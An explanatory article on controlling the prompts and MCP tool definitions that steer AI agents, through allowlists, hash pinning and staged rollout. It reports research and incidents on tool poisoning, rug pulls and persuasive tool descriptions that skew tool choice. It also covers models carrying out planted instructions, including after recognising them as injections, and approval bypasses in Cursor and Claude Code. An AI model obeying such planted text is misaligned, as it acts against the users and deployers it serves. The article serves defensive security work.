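# Allowlists, content-hash pinning and staged rollout for the tools and prompts of AI agents

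## What can change in an agent when its code does not?

Allowlists, content-hash pinning and staged rollout are three controls over the text that steers an AI agent. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program sends the model text, and the model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a database search or a payment function. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model replies with an answer.

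The same generic code could run the loop for an airline's agent and a shoe shop's, and most of the difference in their behavior would come from text in ordinary language. Software teams routinely record each code edit in a repository with its author and date, have a colleague review it, and run automatic tests before it goes live. Much of an agent's text is stored outside the repository, so it doesn't go through these steps.

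### The text that an agent reads

An agent works from four kinds of text. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent, places before the user's messages. A tool definition gives the model a tool's name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. Instruction files and skill files make up the third kind. An agent loads instruction files, commonly named AGENTS.md, from the folder it works in, and they often contain rules for a project. A skill file contains directions for one sort of task, and the agent loads it when such a task comes up. Tool results are whatever the tools send back, such as an order record, a web page or an email.

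An agent's prompts and tool descriptions all end up in the model's context, the text that the model processes at once. The program marks where each piece begins, but the model may still treat a sentence in a tool description as an instruction.

| Text | Where it lives | Who can edit it | Does an edit appear in the deployer's repository? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A source file, or a settings service that the agent reads at start-up | The deployer's developers; anyone with write access to the service | Yes for the source file; no for a direct edit in the service |
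| Tool definition | The deployer's code, an installed package, or a remote server | The deployer; the package's maintainers; the server's operator | Yes for own code; at most a new version number for a package; no for a remote server |
| Instruction or skill file | A project folder, a user's machine, or a shared catalogue | Anyone who can commit to that project; the user; the skill's author | Only if the file sits in the deployer's own repository |
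| Tool result | Nowhere fixed: the tool produces it at each call | Whoever controls the data behind the tool, which may include strangers | No |

An agent's system prompt can change without a commit if the agent reads it from outside the repository. In *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, Velida reviews the security of Biotrackr, his own agent for health data. He keeps the system prompt in his repository, and his deployment pipeline copies it to Azure App Configuration, a Microsoft service that stores settings, where the agent reads it. Someone who edited the prompt directly in that service would bypass the pipeline. The agent would take up the new wording at its next restart, but the commit history would not show the change. Velida defines Biotrackr's twelve tools in the program's code, so rewording one does leave a commit.

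Tool results are the hardest of the four to govern, because they have to change to be useful, so no record of approved text can cover them in general. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) gives the example of a tool that lists GitHub repositories. An attacker plants text that makes the tool return a suggested next step along with the list. The agent treats the suggestion as guidance and acts on it with its own credentials, which may leak data or delete a repository. Software package documentation can carry similar planted instructions, and according to *package security problems for ai agents* (2026), conventional security tools rarely inspect that documentation.

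Ordinary software also depends on other people's work, but the main difference is timing. Developers normally collect third-party parts when they build a program and can check them then, whereas an agent collects some of its parts while it is running. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) describes this as a shift of the attack surface from build-time artifacts to dependencies at inference time, when the model is producing its output.

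### From tool list to tool call

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol. An agent's client, the part of its program that handles connections, requests a list of tools from an MCP server and then calls them. The server can be a program on the same machine or a remote service. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. Automated builds inflate download counts, so the figure indicates wide adoption but not how many agents use MCP.

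In an invented example, a retailer runs a customer-support agent with two tools, look_up_order and issue_refund, both from a remote MCP server that a supplier operates. A session runs as follows.

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns its tool definitions, among them the one for refunds:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "use only after the order number is confirmed",
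  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "order_number": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["order_number"]
  }
}
```

3. The client places the definitions in the model's context, next to the system prompt and the customer's message.
4. The model picks a tool and supplies the arguments. The client sends them to the server in a `tools/call` request, and the server's result goes into the context in its turn.

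"Session" is a loose but convenient name for one run of the agent, from listing the tools to using them. The Model Context Protocol (2026) removed both the opening handshake and the protocol-level session in its July 2026 version, so each request now stands alone.

In step 4, the model acts on the wording of the tool descriptions. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), calls tools "model-controlled" because the model chooses among them based on its understanding of the context. The descriptions provide much of the information for that choice. The same page recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. The call contains the tool's name and arguments but no information about the description that led to it, so a server cannot tell from the call which version of the description the model used.

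The protocol also does not prevent the wording from changing. The fields of a tool definition include a title, icons and an output schema, but no version number or hash. Under the specification, the set of tools "MAY change over time". It must not vary between connections, but it may vary with the caller's permissions, so two clients of the same server can legitimately receive different lists.

A server that has declared support for change notices should send one when its list of tools changes, but only to clients that have opened a stream for this purpose. The subscription rules in the Model Context Protocol (2026) forbid servers to send a type of notice that the client has not requested. The notice does not describe the change, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with an old copy to find out what is different. The protocol's own Python library discards its stored list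 when a notice arrives, however recent the list was. Without a notice, the client may go on using its copy for a time that the server suggests (five minutes in the specification's example) and then fetch a new one. This process gets new wording to the model promptly, and no step in it requires anyone's approval.

### A refund tool with a new description

Suppose the supplier changes the description of issue_refund from "use only after the order number is confirmed" to "use when a customer asks for a refund". The tool's name, its input schema and the code that moves the money stay the same. The retailer has done nothing, so its repository shows no change.

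In the morning a customer writes that a parcel never came, gives an order number and asks for a refund. The new description no longer gives the model a reason to call look_up_order first and check that the order exists and belongs to this customer. The schema still requires an order number, but it accepts any string, including one the customer made up. Measurement is needed to tell whether a particular model would now skip the look-up, and how often, since the system prompt may separately require it.

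The edit was probably made by a technical writer who found the old sentence stiff, but it could also have been an attack. Security researchers call it tool poisoning when someone hides instructions to the model in a tool definition, and a rug pull when a tool turns harmful after its users have approved it. The retailer loses the same money whether or not the edit was malicious, which is a reason to use controls that don't depend on guessing anyone's intentions.

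At least one vendor documents the same weakness in its own product. Apollo GraphQL makes an MCP server that turns stored queries to a company's data into tools, and Apollo GraphQL's *Limitations* explains that the server keeps each query separate from the text the model sees. Changing a tool's description therefore cannot add a new path through the server's code, but the page acknowledges that it can still steer an agent. The server can also pick up changes while it is running, and it applies them immediately, without requiring approval or comparing the live tool list with an approved copy. Apollo advises treating the sources of those definitions as trusted inputs, so in practice security depends on who can edit them.

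### Three controls

An allowlist is a list of what an agent may load or call, and the program refuses everything else. The retailer's list might name the supplier's server and the two tools. If the supplier adds a third tool next week that exports customer records, its definition never reaches the model. But if the list holds only names, the reworded issue_refund still gets through.

Pinning lets the retailer's program detect such an edit. A content hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a text's bytes, and in practice it differs whenever the bytes differ. A pin is a stored record of the exact version or hash that someone approved. Each time the server returns its definitions, the retailer's program computes their hashes and compares them with the pins before any definition enters the model's context. On the morning of the edit, the hash for issue_refund would not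 match its pin, and the program could withhold the tool until a person had looked at the new sentence.

Once the reviewer is inclined to accept a change, the deployer can use a staged rollout, releasing the change to a growing share of use and checking it before each increase. The small share that receives the change first is called the canary. Before that, the deployer usually runs a differential test, giving the old and new versions the same tasks and comparing what they do. For the refund agent, an obvious thing to compare is the proportion of refunds that follow an order look-up. If it falls, the deployer returns to the last approved version, which is called rollback.

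Pinning compares hashes, so it detects changes in text but not in behaviour. A corrected typo produces the same mismatch as the new refund description. It is worse when every hash matches but the agent acts differently, for example after the model's supplier has updated the model. A staged rollout detects changed behaviour whatever its cause, as long as the cause reaches the canary before it reaches everyone else.

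Content-hash pinning and staged rollout belong together. Without a pin, a supplier's edit to a tool description on a remote server reaches every customer's conversation at once, so the deployer can't watch its effect on a small group first. A pin blocks the edit and turns it into a proposed release, which the deployer can then try on a small scale. With pinning alone, a reviewer has to read the new description and guess how a model will interpret it.

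### The OWASP recommendation

The best-known statement of the combined advice is in the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025), released in December 2025 by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. Its fourth entry, ASI04, "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", covers the risk that third-party tools, prompts, models or other agents are malicious or have been tampered with.

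Velida counts nine controls in the entry and quotes from each. One of them combines hashing with rollout. As he quotes it, the control begins "Pin prompts, tools, and configs by content hash and commit ID" (a commit ID identifies one recorded edit in a repository). It then calls for staged rollout with differential tests, and for automatic rollback on "hash drift or behavioral change", so either changed text or changed behaviour can trigger a rollback. Velida is a second-hand source for this wording, but the newsletter Angles of Attack quotes the start of the entry's definition in the same words he does, which is some reason to trust his copying.

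Allowlists appear in a different control, about software packages, which begins "Allowlist and pin" as Velida quotes it. Another control puts prompts under version control with peer review, and a third has the deployer check hashes again at run time. Combining all three into a single scheme is thus a modest extension of what OWASP recommends.

OWASP credits more than 100 contributors and a review board with members from bodies such as NIST, the American standards institute, and the Alan Turing Institute. The recommendation is therefore a considered opinion among practitioners, but OWASP offers no trial showing that the combination prevents harm. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, includes pinned versions and monitoring for drift in his January 2026 summary of the main mitigations, but leaves out staged rollout.

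Velida's example of pinning is looser than the control he quotes, which calls for a content hash. He pins Biotrackr's base images, the ready-made system files on which his agent runs, to the version label "10.0". Microsoft publishes new contents under that label when it patches the images, so the label does not fix what they contain. On staged rollout, the control as he quotes it gives no size for the first stage, no duration, and no measure of how much an agent's behaviour must shift before the rollback begins.

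## How much can a few words change what an agent does?

The OWASP control calls for a rollback when an agent's behaviour changes, so a deployer needs to know roughly how much change to expect from an edit. The evidence includes a few accidents that companies have explained publicly and experiments that change only the text. Attacks provide more data, but attackers choose words for their effect, so an attack's success rate is a poor guide to routine edits.

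### Two sentences in Claude Code's system prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a Claude model to read and edit a developer's files. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had got worse. In a postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes, one of them a change in wording.

Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4.7, a model that tended to write at length. Long answers helped on hard problems but used more tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Engineers therefore added two sentences to the agent's system prompt. One limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, and the other limited final answers to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested the addition for several weeks, saw no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released it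 with the model on 16 April.

While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each line did (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the length limits on 20 April, four days after releasing them.

A 3% drop is small, and Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give the number of tasks in it, or say whether the figure means percentage points. It also blames the length limits "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same two sentences might be harmless in a different prompt. The case is still unusually informative because the ablation linked the drop to particular lines, and the drop appeared in two models. The lines don't mention code, so a reviewer would have seen a rule about style, and probably a welcome one. Anthropic doesn't explain how the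 limits contributed to the drop, but it says verbosity makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems, so limiting the model's words may also have limited how much reasoning it could write out.

The other two changes did not alter the prompt. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium, because long thinking could make the program look frozen. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it released an update that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the program clear it again on every later turn, so the agent lost the reasons for its earlier actions and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

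These two problems overlapped for twelve days, and the length limits took effect six days after the bug was fixed. Each change reached a different share of traffic on its own schedule. According to Anthropic, the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation and was at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. Neither the staff's own use of the product nor the company's evaluations initially reproduced the problems users reported. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find its cause.

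Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It will also restrict model-specific text to the model it is meant for. The length limits were a response to verbosity particular to Opus 4.7, but they also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. More of Anthropic's staff will use the same build as customers. Any change that might reduce intelligence will be rolled out gradually, with a soak period, which is a fixed time the change stays at one stage so that slow effects can appear.

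Anthropic's remedies resemble OWASP's advice on staged rollout, and Anthropic had already tested the change for weeks. Pinning would not have helped, because Anthropic itself had approved the text. A canary release might have helped, but four days of partial traffic would reveal a 3% drop only if enough tasks passed through it.

### Grok's prompt in May and July 2025

xAI had two much more visible failures with Grok, its chatbot, which replies to posts on the social network X. The company traced both to instructions in the prompt.

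On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a statement on 15 May, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

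On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time xAI attributed the behaviour to an update to code upstream of the bot, rather than to an unauthorised edit. Its explanation of 12 July said the update had brought deprecated instructions back into use. These told Grok, among other things, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people, and when users posted extremist views the bot echoed them. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI's engineers identified the responsible lines by ablation, as Anthropic's later did, and xAI said the underlying language model had not contributed.

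The two cases call for different controls. In May, an employee or someone with an employee's access bypassed the review, and a program that compared the live prompt with an approved hash could have blocked the new text. In July, the company released the update itself. A hash check of the complete prompt the model received might still have flagged the change, because the old instructions would have altered that text. But if the same people had approved a new hash with the update, the check would have passed, and only a trial of the new version could have revealed the problem.

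Neither of xAI's statements gives a rate, such as the share of replies affected. They show that a few lines can cause a public scandal within hours, but not what an average edit does.

### One added sentence in a tool description

Experiments on tool descriptions give better estimates because researchers can vary the words and keep the tool the same. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues took 258 user queries from a public benchmark, each needing a single tool. For each query, they offered the model two copies of that tool, with the same function and arguments, and edited the description of one copy. They ran every query twice, swapping the order of the copies, and counted how often the model called each copy correctly. This gave 516 trials for each combination of edit and model.

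The swap was necessary because position has a large effect. When the two descriptions were identical, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly used the first-listed copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never correctly used the second copy.

Each value in the table is correct use of the edited copy divided by correct use of the original, so 1 means the edit made no difference.

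| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One added sentence that praises the tool and urges its use | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| One added sentence that claims active maintenance | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| An added usage example | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| A longer rewrite | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| A shorter rewrite | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| A rewrite in a professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| A rewrite in a casual tone | 1.09 | 0.95 |
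| An added translation | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Several edits together | 12.19 | 11.22 |

The amount of changed text predicts its effect very poorly. Rewriting a description in another tone, which can change every sentence, moved usage by about a tenth at most, while adding a single sentence multiplied usage by more than seven. The choice of verb can also matter. GPT-4.1's ratio was 4.80 when the added sentence claimed that someone maintains the tool, but only 1.18 when an equally short sentence claimed that people contribute to it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same two sentences made practically no difference. Reading only the long edits is therefore the wrong way to review changes, and a rule learned on one model may fail on another.

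Faghih and colleagues also tested the most effective edits on ten models. On average, the models correctly used the copy with the added praise in 81.8% of cases and the original in 7.3%. The most lopsided result they highlight was for o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, with 87.2% for the copy and zero for the original.

These numbers come from a special case in which two equally good tools compete for the same calls. GPT-4.1 solved 81.0% of the queries when the descriptions were identical and 78.9% when one of them included the sentence of praise, so the edit made little difference to the user. It mostly moved calls from one copy to the other. That matters a lot to competing suppliers, and to a deployer if the favoured supplier charges more or handles data badly. A retailer whose agent has only one refund tool doesn't have this problem. Its risk is that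 the agent skips an order look-up, which the experiment didn't test.

### Whole descriptions rewritten

Other researchers have replaced entire descriptions, which allows more room for persuasion. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) automated the rewriting. They chose ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, and gathered five real services for each. A language model then rewrote the name and description of one service. The researchers measured how often an agent picked that service across 100 queries, gave the language model the score, and asked it to try again, for ten rounds in all.

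Before any rewriting, a service received about 20% of the calls, as expected with five to choose from. The best rewrites raised the average to 81.6% for DeepSeek's chat model and 73.6% for gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Llama 3.1, the least affected of the six models, reached 34.0%. These averages use the highest score from all ten rounds, which overstates the method's effect a little because some rounds will have scored well by luck.

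For comparison, the researchers also attached a short, fixed set of promotional claims to each description, adapted from edits by Faghih and colleagues. These claims were written without search or feedback, yet they beat the optimised rewrites on every one of the six models except DeepSeek, and reached 89.5% with Grok 3 Mini. The headline figure of 81% comes from repeatedly revised and usually much longer text, but the evidence doesn't show that length or optimisation is what makes wording effective.

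The optimised rewrites did hold up better than the fixed claims when Sneh and colleagues had the agent's model restate every description in neutral language before choosing. The service with the fixed claims fell to between 20.4% and 37.5% of calls, depending on the model, while the one with the optimised rewrite kept between 27.2% and 63.3%. But if a model restates the descriptions afresh in each session, the agent works from text that nobody has approved. A deployer who wanted both paraphrasing and pinning would have to paraphrase once, review the result and pin that.

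ToolTweak changes names as well as descriptions, so its gains can't all be credited to the descriptions. In a side test, Sneh and colleagues found very different selection rates for two identical tools whose names differed only in a final "1" or "2". Faghih and colleagues used the same endings for their two copies, so part of the position effect they measured may be a preference for names ending in "1" rather than for the first place in the list.

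Both of these projects studied salesmanship, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary bad writing in *From Docs to Descriptions*. Across 10,831 MCP servers, they found 3,449 cases in which a description gave a parameter the wrong meaning and 3,093 in which it left out what the tool returns. They then assembled ten groups of five real servers that do the same job, such as managing a calendar or searching files. In each group, they rewrote one server's descriptions to correct errors, explain when to use each tool, and document its inputs, results and side effects, and they left the other four servers' descriptions unchanged. Over 1,000 queries, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, ranging from 65% to 81% across the groups.

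A separate experiment varied one quality of the tool descriptions at a time. The model chose a tool in 17.8% of cases when its description clearly stated what it was for and when to call it, and in 6.2% when it did not. Accurate descriptions of behaviour and parameters raised the rate from 7.1% to 15.9%. Conciseness made little difference (10.6% against 9.1%).

The researchers acknowledge that the 72% may partly reflect a difference in length between the rewritten descriptions and the competitors', although they say they kept the lengths from differing significantly. Length is unlikely to be the main cause, since lengthening a description gave GPT-4.1 a ratio of only 1.32 in the experiment by Faghih and colleagues. A bigger weakness of the 72% figure is that it is compared with the 20% expected by chance, and the researchers do not report how often the model picked the same server before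 the rewrite. They also used only one model, a small one that OpenAI released in 2024.

Even heavily discounted, the result matters for change control. A supplier who corrects a sloppy tool description only to make it accurate may redirect as many calls as one who boasts. A reviewer would have good reason to approve the correction, but the agent's tool choices could still shift the day it goes live.

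### Descriptions that carry hidden instructions

The experiments so far changed how a description presents its own tool. A poisoned description can also influence how the model uses other tools, because the model reads all the definitions together. This can happen even if the poisoned tool never runs, so blocking calls to a suspicious tool is not enough if its description still reaches the model.

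Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, built the first large benchmark for this attack. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, added poisoned definitions, and gave the model harmless user requests. An attack succeeded if the model then called a legitimate tool to carry out the attacker's action. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models rarely refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the planted text.

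Putting stock phrases meant to override other instructions in front of the planted text raised the average success rate by only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points. The researchers also copied malicious text from an older benchmark, whose attacks arrive in tool results, into tool descriptions. It almost never worked there, with a success rate of 0.1% at best on Qwen3-8B. They argue that a tool result stands out because it is the latest thing in the model's context, whereas a description is one of many. The effect of a sentence evidently depends on where it appears in the model's context, so a deployer can't judge text in isolation from the agent that will read it.

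These results all date from 2025 and come from models that the leading companies have since replaced. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 newer and older models in July 2026. They ran 45 attack scenarios on each model through eleven frameworks (ready-made libraries for building agents) and through OpenAI's plain interface. The tools actually ran, and a server the researchers controlled recorded any data it received.

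Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid runs, but the rate varied widely between models. It was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Fable 5's figure excludes runs that ended in an error, many of them because the provider's content filter intervened. Counting those runs as successful attacks would raise it to 13.5%, though that seems a harsh way to count. "Success" also covers different outcomes. In 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, the planted secret verifiably reached the attacker's server. In about half, the model made the harmful call to a dummy tool that recorded it and sent nothing.

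The 36.5% of 2025 and the 22.9% of 2026 are not a reliable measure of how much models have improved, because the two studies used different attacks, surrounding software and definitions of success. These differences can evidently outweigh any progress in the models. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, and attacks on it succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but 3.6% of the time in the newer test, though the provider may also have served different versions of the model.

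Comparisons within the newer study are safer, and they show mixed results. The attack success rate for Anthropic's Sonnet model fell from 14.5% in version 4.5 to 1.9% in version 5, while the rate for Mistral's largest model rose from 21.6% to 43.7% between generations. A newer model is therefore not always more resistant, and an agent could lose most of its resistance when its deployer switches suppliers, even if the prompt and tool definitions stay the same. Recognising an attack doesn't always prevent it either. In four of the ten successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection (planted instructions) but still carried it out.

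*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed results from misleading tool descriptions, tested on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests used a protocol through which websites offer tools to agents.

The frameworks provided almost no defence. Shaikh and Montaruli read their code and found that none checks a description before passing it to the model, offers an allowlist for descriptions, or compares a new tool list with the previous one. A deployer who wants pinning has to add it. The researchers also tried a scanner that searches descriptions for suspicious patterns. It rejected only 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions.

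### Newer models and ordinary wording

A model that resists poisoned tool descriptions can still change its behavior after ordinary rewording. A poisoned description contains an instruction to do something the user plainly didn't want, such as sending a secret file to a stranger, and developers can train a model to notice that. The new description of the retailer's refund tool is a legitimate instruction from a legitimate supplier, so a model that follows tool descriptions faithfully should act on it. Better training could even increase the effect of such an edit, because developers also train models to follow instructions.

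The experiments on wording and tool choice don't establish how much wording affects current models. Faghih and colleagues and Sneh and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, and the 2026 study of flawed descriptions used gpt-4o-mini. Even among these older models, the more capable ones were not reliably less sensitive to wording, since o4-mini responded more strongly to praise than the small open models did. The most recent evidence on harmless wording comes from Anthropic in April 2026, when a limit on answer length lowered a coding score for two of the strongest models it then offered.

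## What should an allowlist entry name, and who vouches for it?

Even if deployers can't predict which rewording will change an agent's behaviour, they can use an allowlist to limit whose wording reaches the model. The allowlist's strength depends on where a program enforces it and what each entry names.

### Four places to enforce the list

The earliest place to enforce an allowlist is the registry, the catalogue from which people install MCP servers. In JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings*, an administrator allows servers one at a time in JFrog's catalogue, and developers can get only those from it. But a developer can bypass the catalogue by typing another server's address straight into the client, so JFrog also generates settings that make Claude Code check servers against an allowlist.

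The client can enforce an allowlist because it starts or contacts the servers. By default, Claude Code has no allowlist and users can connect any server they choose, according to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*. Once an administrator sets one up, Claude Code checks each server before loading it and again when a user reconnects it.

A gateway is a program between the clients and the servers that forwards only permitted traffic. One gateway can serve several brands of client, so the same list doesn't have to be written in each one's format. But it covers only the traffic that passes through it. A server on the user's own machine normally communicates with the client directly, and a remote server can too unless the network blocks the direct route.

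The narrowest allowlist names individual tools. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes one in Enclawed, an agent platform from Metere's own company. Its list for Google's Gmail server contains only tools for reading mail and writing drafts, so that an agent can use the server without getting every tool it might offer. If planted text persuades the model to call `delete_everything`, Enclawed refuses the call before sending anything to Google.

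Metere tried 31 disguised tool names, with look-alike letters, stray spaces or extra commands, and Enclawed refused them all. It also refused 27,025 more that a language model invented. These additional names add little evidence, because Enclawed accepts only exact matches and a disguised name can't match exactly. The tests are evidence that the check has no obvious bug, but they don't show that the permitted tools are safe.

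Enclawed applies this list when the model calls a tool. The model still chooses from the server's complete tool list, so a forbidden tool's description can enter the context and misdirect the model's use of other tools, as in the MCPTox attacks. A deployer should therefore remove the definitions of unlisted tools before the model sees them, and also refuse calls to those tools.

### Why the default should be refusal

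The retailer's allowlist would block a new tool for exporting customer records. A denylist blocks only the tools on it, so it would let this one through if nobody had known to add it. The tool could also appear without a restart, since Anthropic explains that Claude Code supports the protocol's change notices, which let a server update its tools while connected.

In the code editor Cursor, an allowlist entry can cover one tool or, with the wildcard `server:*`, all of a server's tools, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls*. The wildcard also admits every tool that the server adds later, without a new entry.

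Mistakes are also safer under an allowlist. Anthropic gives the example of the pattern `https://staging.example.com/*`, which matches only the standard port, 443. A denylist with this pattern fails to block a server at port 8443 on the same host, whereas an allowlist would block a legitimate server there and somebody would complain.

The complaint may take a while to arrive, though, because Claude Code can drop a blocked server without showing the user that a policy is the reason. Anthropic therefore advises administrators to warn users before adding a restriction.

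### What an entry can name

An entry has to identify a server or tool by something, and each identifier leaves a different part free to change.

| The entry names | Substitution it stops | Substitution it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| A display name | A server under an unlisted name | Any program or address under the listed name |
| A launch command | A different program or different arguments | New contents behind the same command, such as a later package release |
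| A web address | A server at another address | Anything the operator changes at that address |
| A package version | A release with another version number | New contents under a reused version label; text the package fetches while running |
| A publisher's key | Anything signed by someone else, or unsigned | Any update signed with that key |
| A content hash | Any change to the hashed bytes | Any change outside those bytes |

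A display name is the weakest way to identify a server in an allowlist because whoever configures the server chooses the name. StackOne quotes Anthropic's warning that name-only allowlists are "not a security control". Claude Code lets administrators use stricter entries that specify a server's web address or launch command. If the list contains any web address, every remote server must match a listed address. If it contains any launch command, every local server must match a listed command exactly.

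Even an exact command may not determine which code runs. The entry that JFrog generates names a registry and a package, `@jfrog/agent-guard`, but no package version, so it depends on what the registry delivers that day. Adding a version number helps if the registry never replaces a published version. Microsoft's "10.0" label, which Velida used as a pin, shows that not every publisher keeps its versions fixed.

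An allowlist entry that names a web address blocks an impostor at another address, but it still allows the retailer's reworded refund tool, because the supplier changed the description at the address the retailer had approved.

### What administrators can restrict

Claude Code lets administrators turn MCP off almost completely, install a fixed set of servers, publish an approved list from which users choose, or only block servers they know to be bad. An approved list is binding only if the administrator also sets `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`. Otherwise, Claude Code merges in allowlists from user and project settings, so the users it restricts can broaden the list.

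Administrators can also restrict individual tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule in Claude Code can name one tool or a whole server, and administrators can make the program ignore permission rules from users and projects. In Claude Desktop, each server that an administrator provides can have a "tool policy" that sets a permission for each tool by name.

Claude Code's server entries match a name, an address or a command, not the text of a tool definition. The retailer could use the strictest settings available and still receive the new refund description.

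A client update can also change what an allowlist does. Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code checked the administrator's own fixed set of servers against the allowlist. Newer versions skip that check for most of them. If an administrator had used the allowlist to block some of those servers, they will start loading after the update, with no prompt or notice.

### Two approvals that outlived what people had approved

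When approval depends only on a tool's name, the command behind that name can change without a new approval. Cursor used to have this problem. A project's configuration file lists MCP servers, each with a name and often a command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve a server the first time it appeared, but Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied the approval to the name and never checked the command again.

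The three researchers, from the security company Check Point, added a server with a harmless command and had the user approve it. They then replaced the command with one that gave them remote control of the machine. Cursor ran the new command without asking every time the user opened the project. In its advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), Cursor called the result "remote and persistent code execution". According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136*, an attacker first needed write access to a branch the victim was using, or a way to write files on the victim's machine.

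Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. Any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. Canonicalization could prevent the unnecessary prompts caused by changes in spacing.

Claude Code had the same weakness in early 2026 versions. Belt's *MCP Config Swap* found that version 2.1.63 stored only the names of approved project servers, so a new command under an approved name ran without an approval prompt. Anthropic closed his report as informative, reasoning that anyone who can edit a project's configuration already has significant trust within that project.

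*Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (Immersive Labs, August 2026), by Kev Breen, describes a risk of approving a whole folder. A maintainer who trusted a public project's folder months ago switches to a stranger's branch to review a fix submitted as a pull request. The branch contains a `.mcp.json` file, where projects list their MCP servers. One server is called "playwright", the name of a common browser-testing tool, but the attacker chose the command that it runs. In Breen's demonstration, Claude Code ran that command as soon as it opened, to get a list of tools from the supposed server. He had not typed a request and didn't need to be signed in.

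This attack requires less of the attacker than the Cursor flaw did, because anyone can open a pull request on a public project. But Anthropic replied that Claude Code was working as designed. It said that trusting a folder covers its configuration and anything later checked out into it, including other branches, and that a malicious branch in a trusted repository is "outside the threat model of the trust prompt". Anthropic compared this to Workspace Trust in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, where new content in a trusted folder also doesn't trigger the prompt again.

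Breen agrees that the behaviour fits Anthropic's model, but he thinks the model is wrong because trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone proposes for it. The comparison with VS Code is also incomplete, because VS Code has a second check for the kind of file that Breen used. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, users must confirm that they trust an MCP server when they add it or change its configuration.

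Anthropic says each server in `.mcp.json` also needs its own approval, although a project's settings can grant that approval once the user has trusted the folder. Breen mentions no such setting, so it isn't clear why he saw no prompt.

Mindgard had reported similar behaviour in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI in February 2026, and all three companies declined to treat it as a vulnerability. OpenAI worried that frequent prompts would cause approval fatigue, in which people click yes without reading. Mindgard answers that a project's server configuration rarely changes, and that Cursor and VS Code already show such prompts. Anthropic told Mindgard that users should rely on ordinary safeguards such as code review. That may work for a change that colleagues review before merging, but the critics have the better argument for files that can start programs, because in Breen's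 case the command runs when the maintainer opens the branch to review it.

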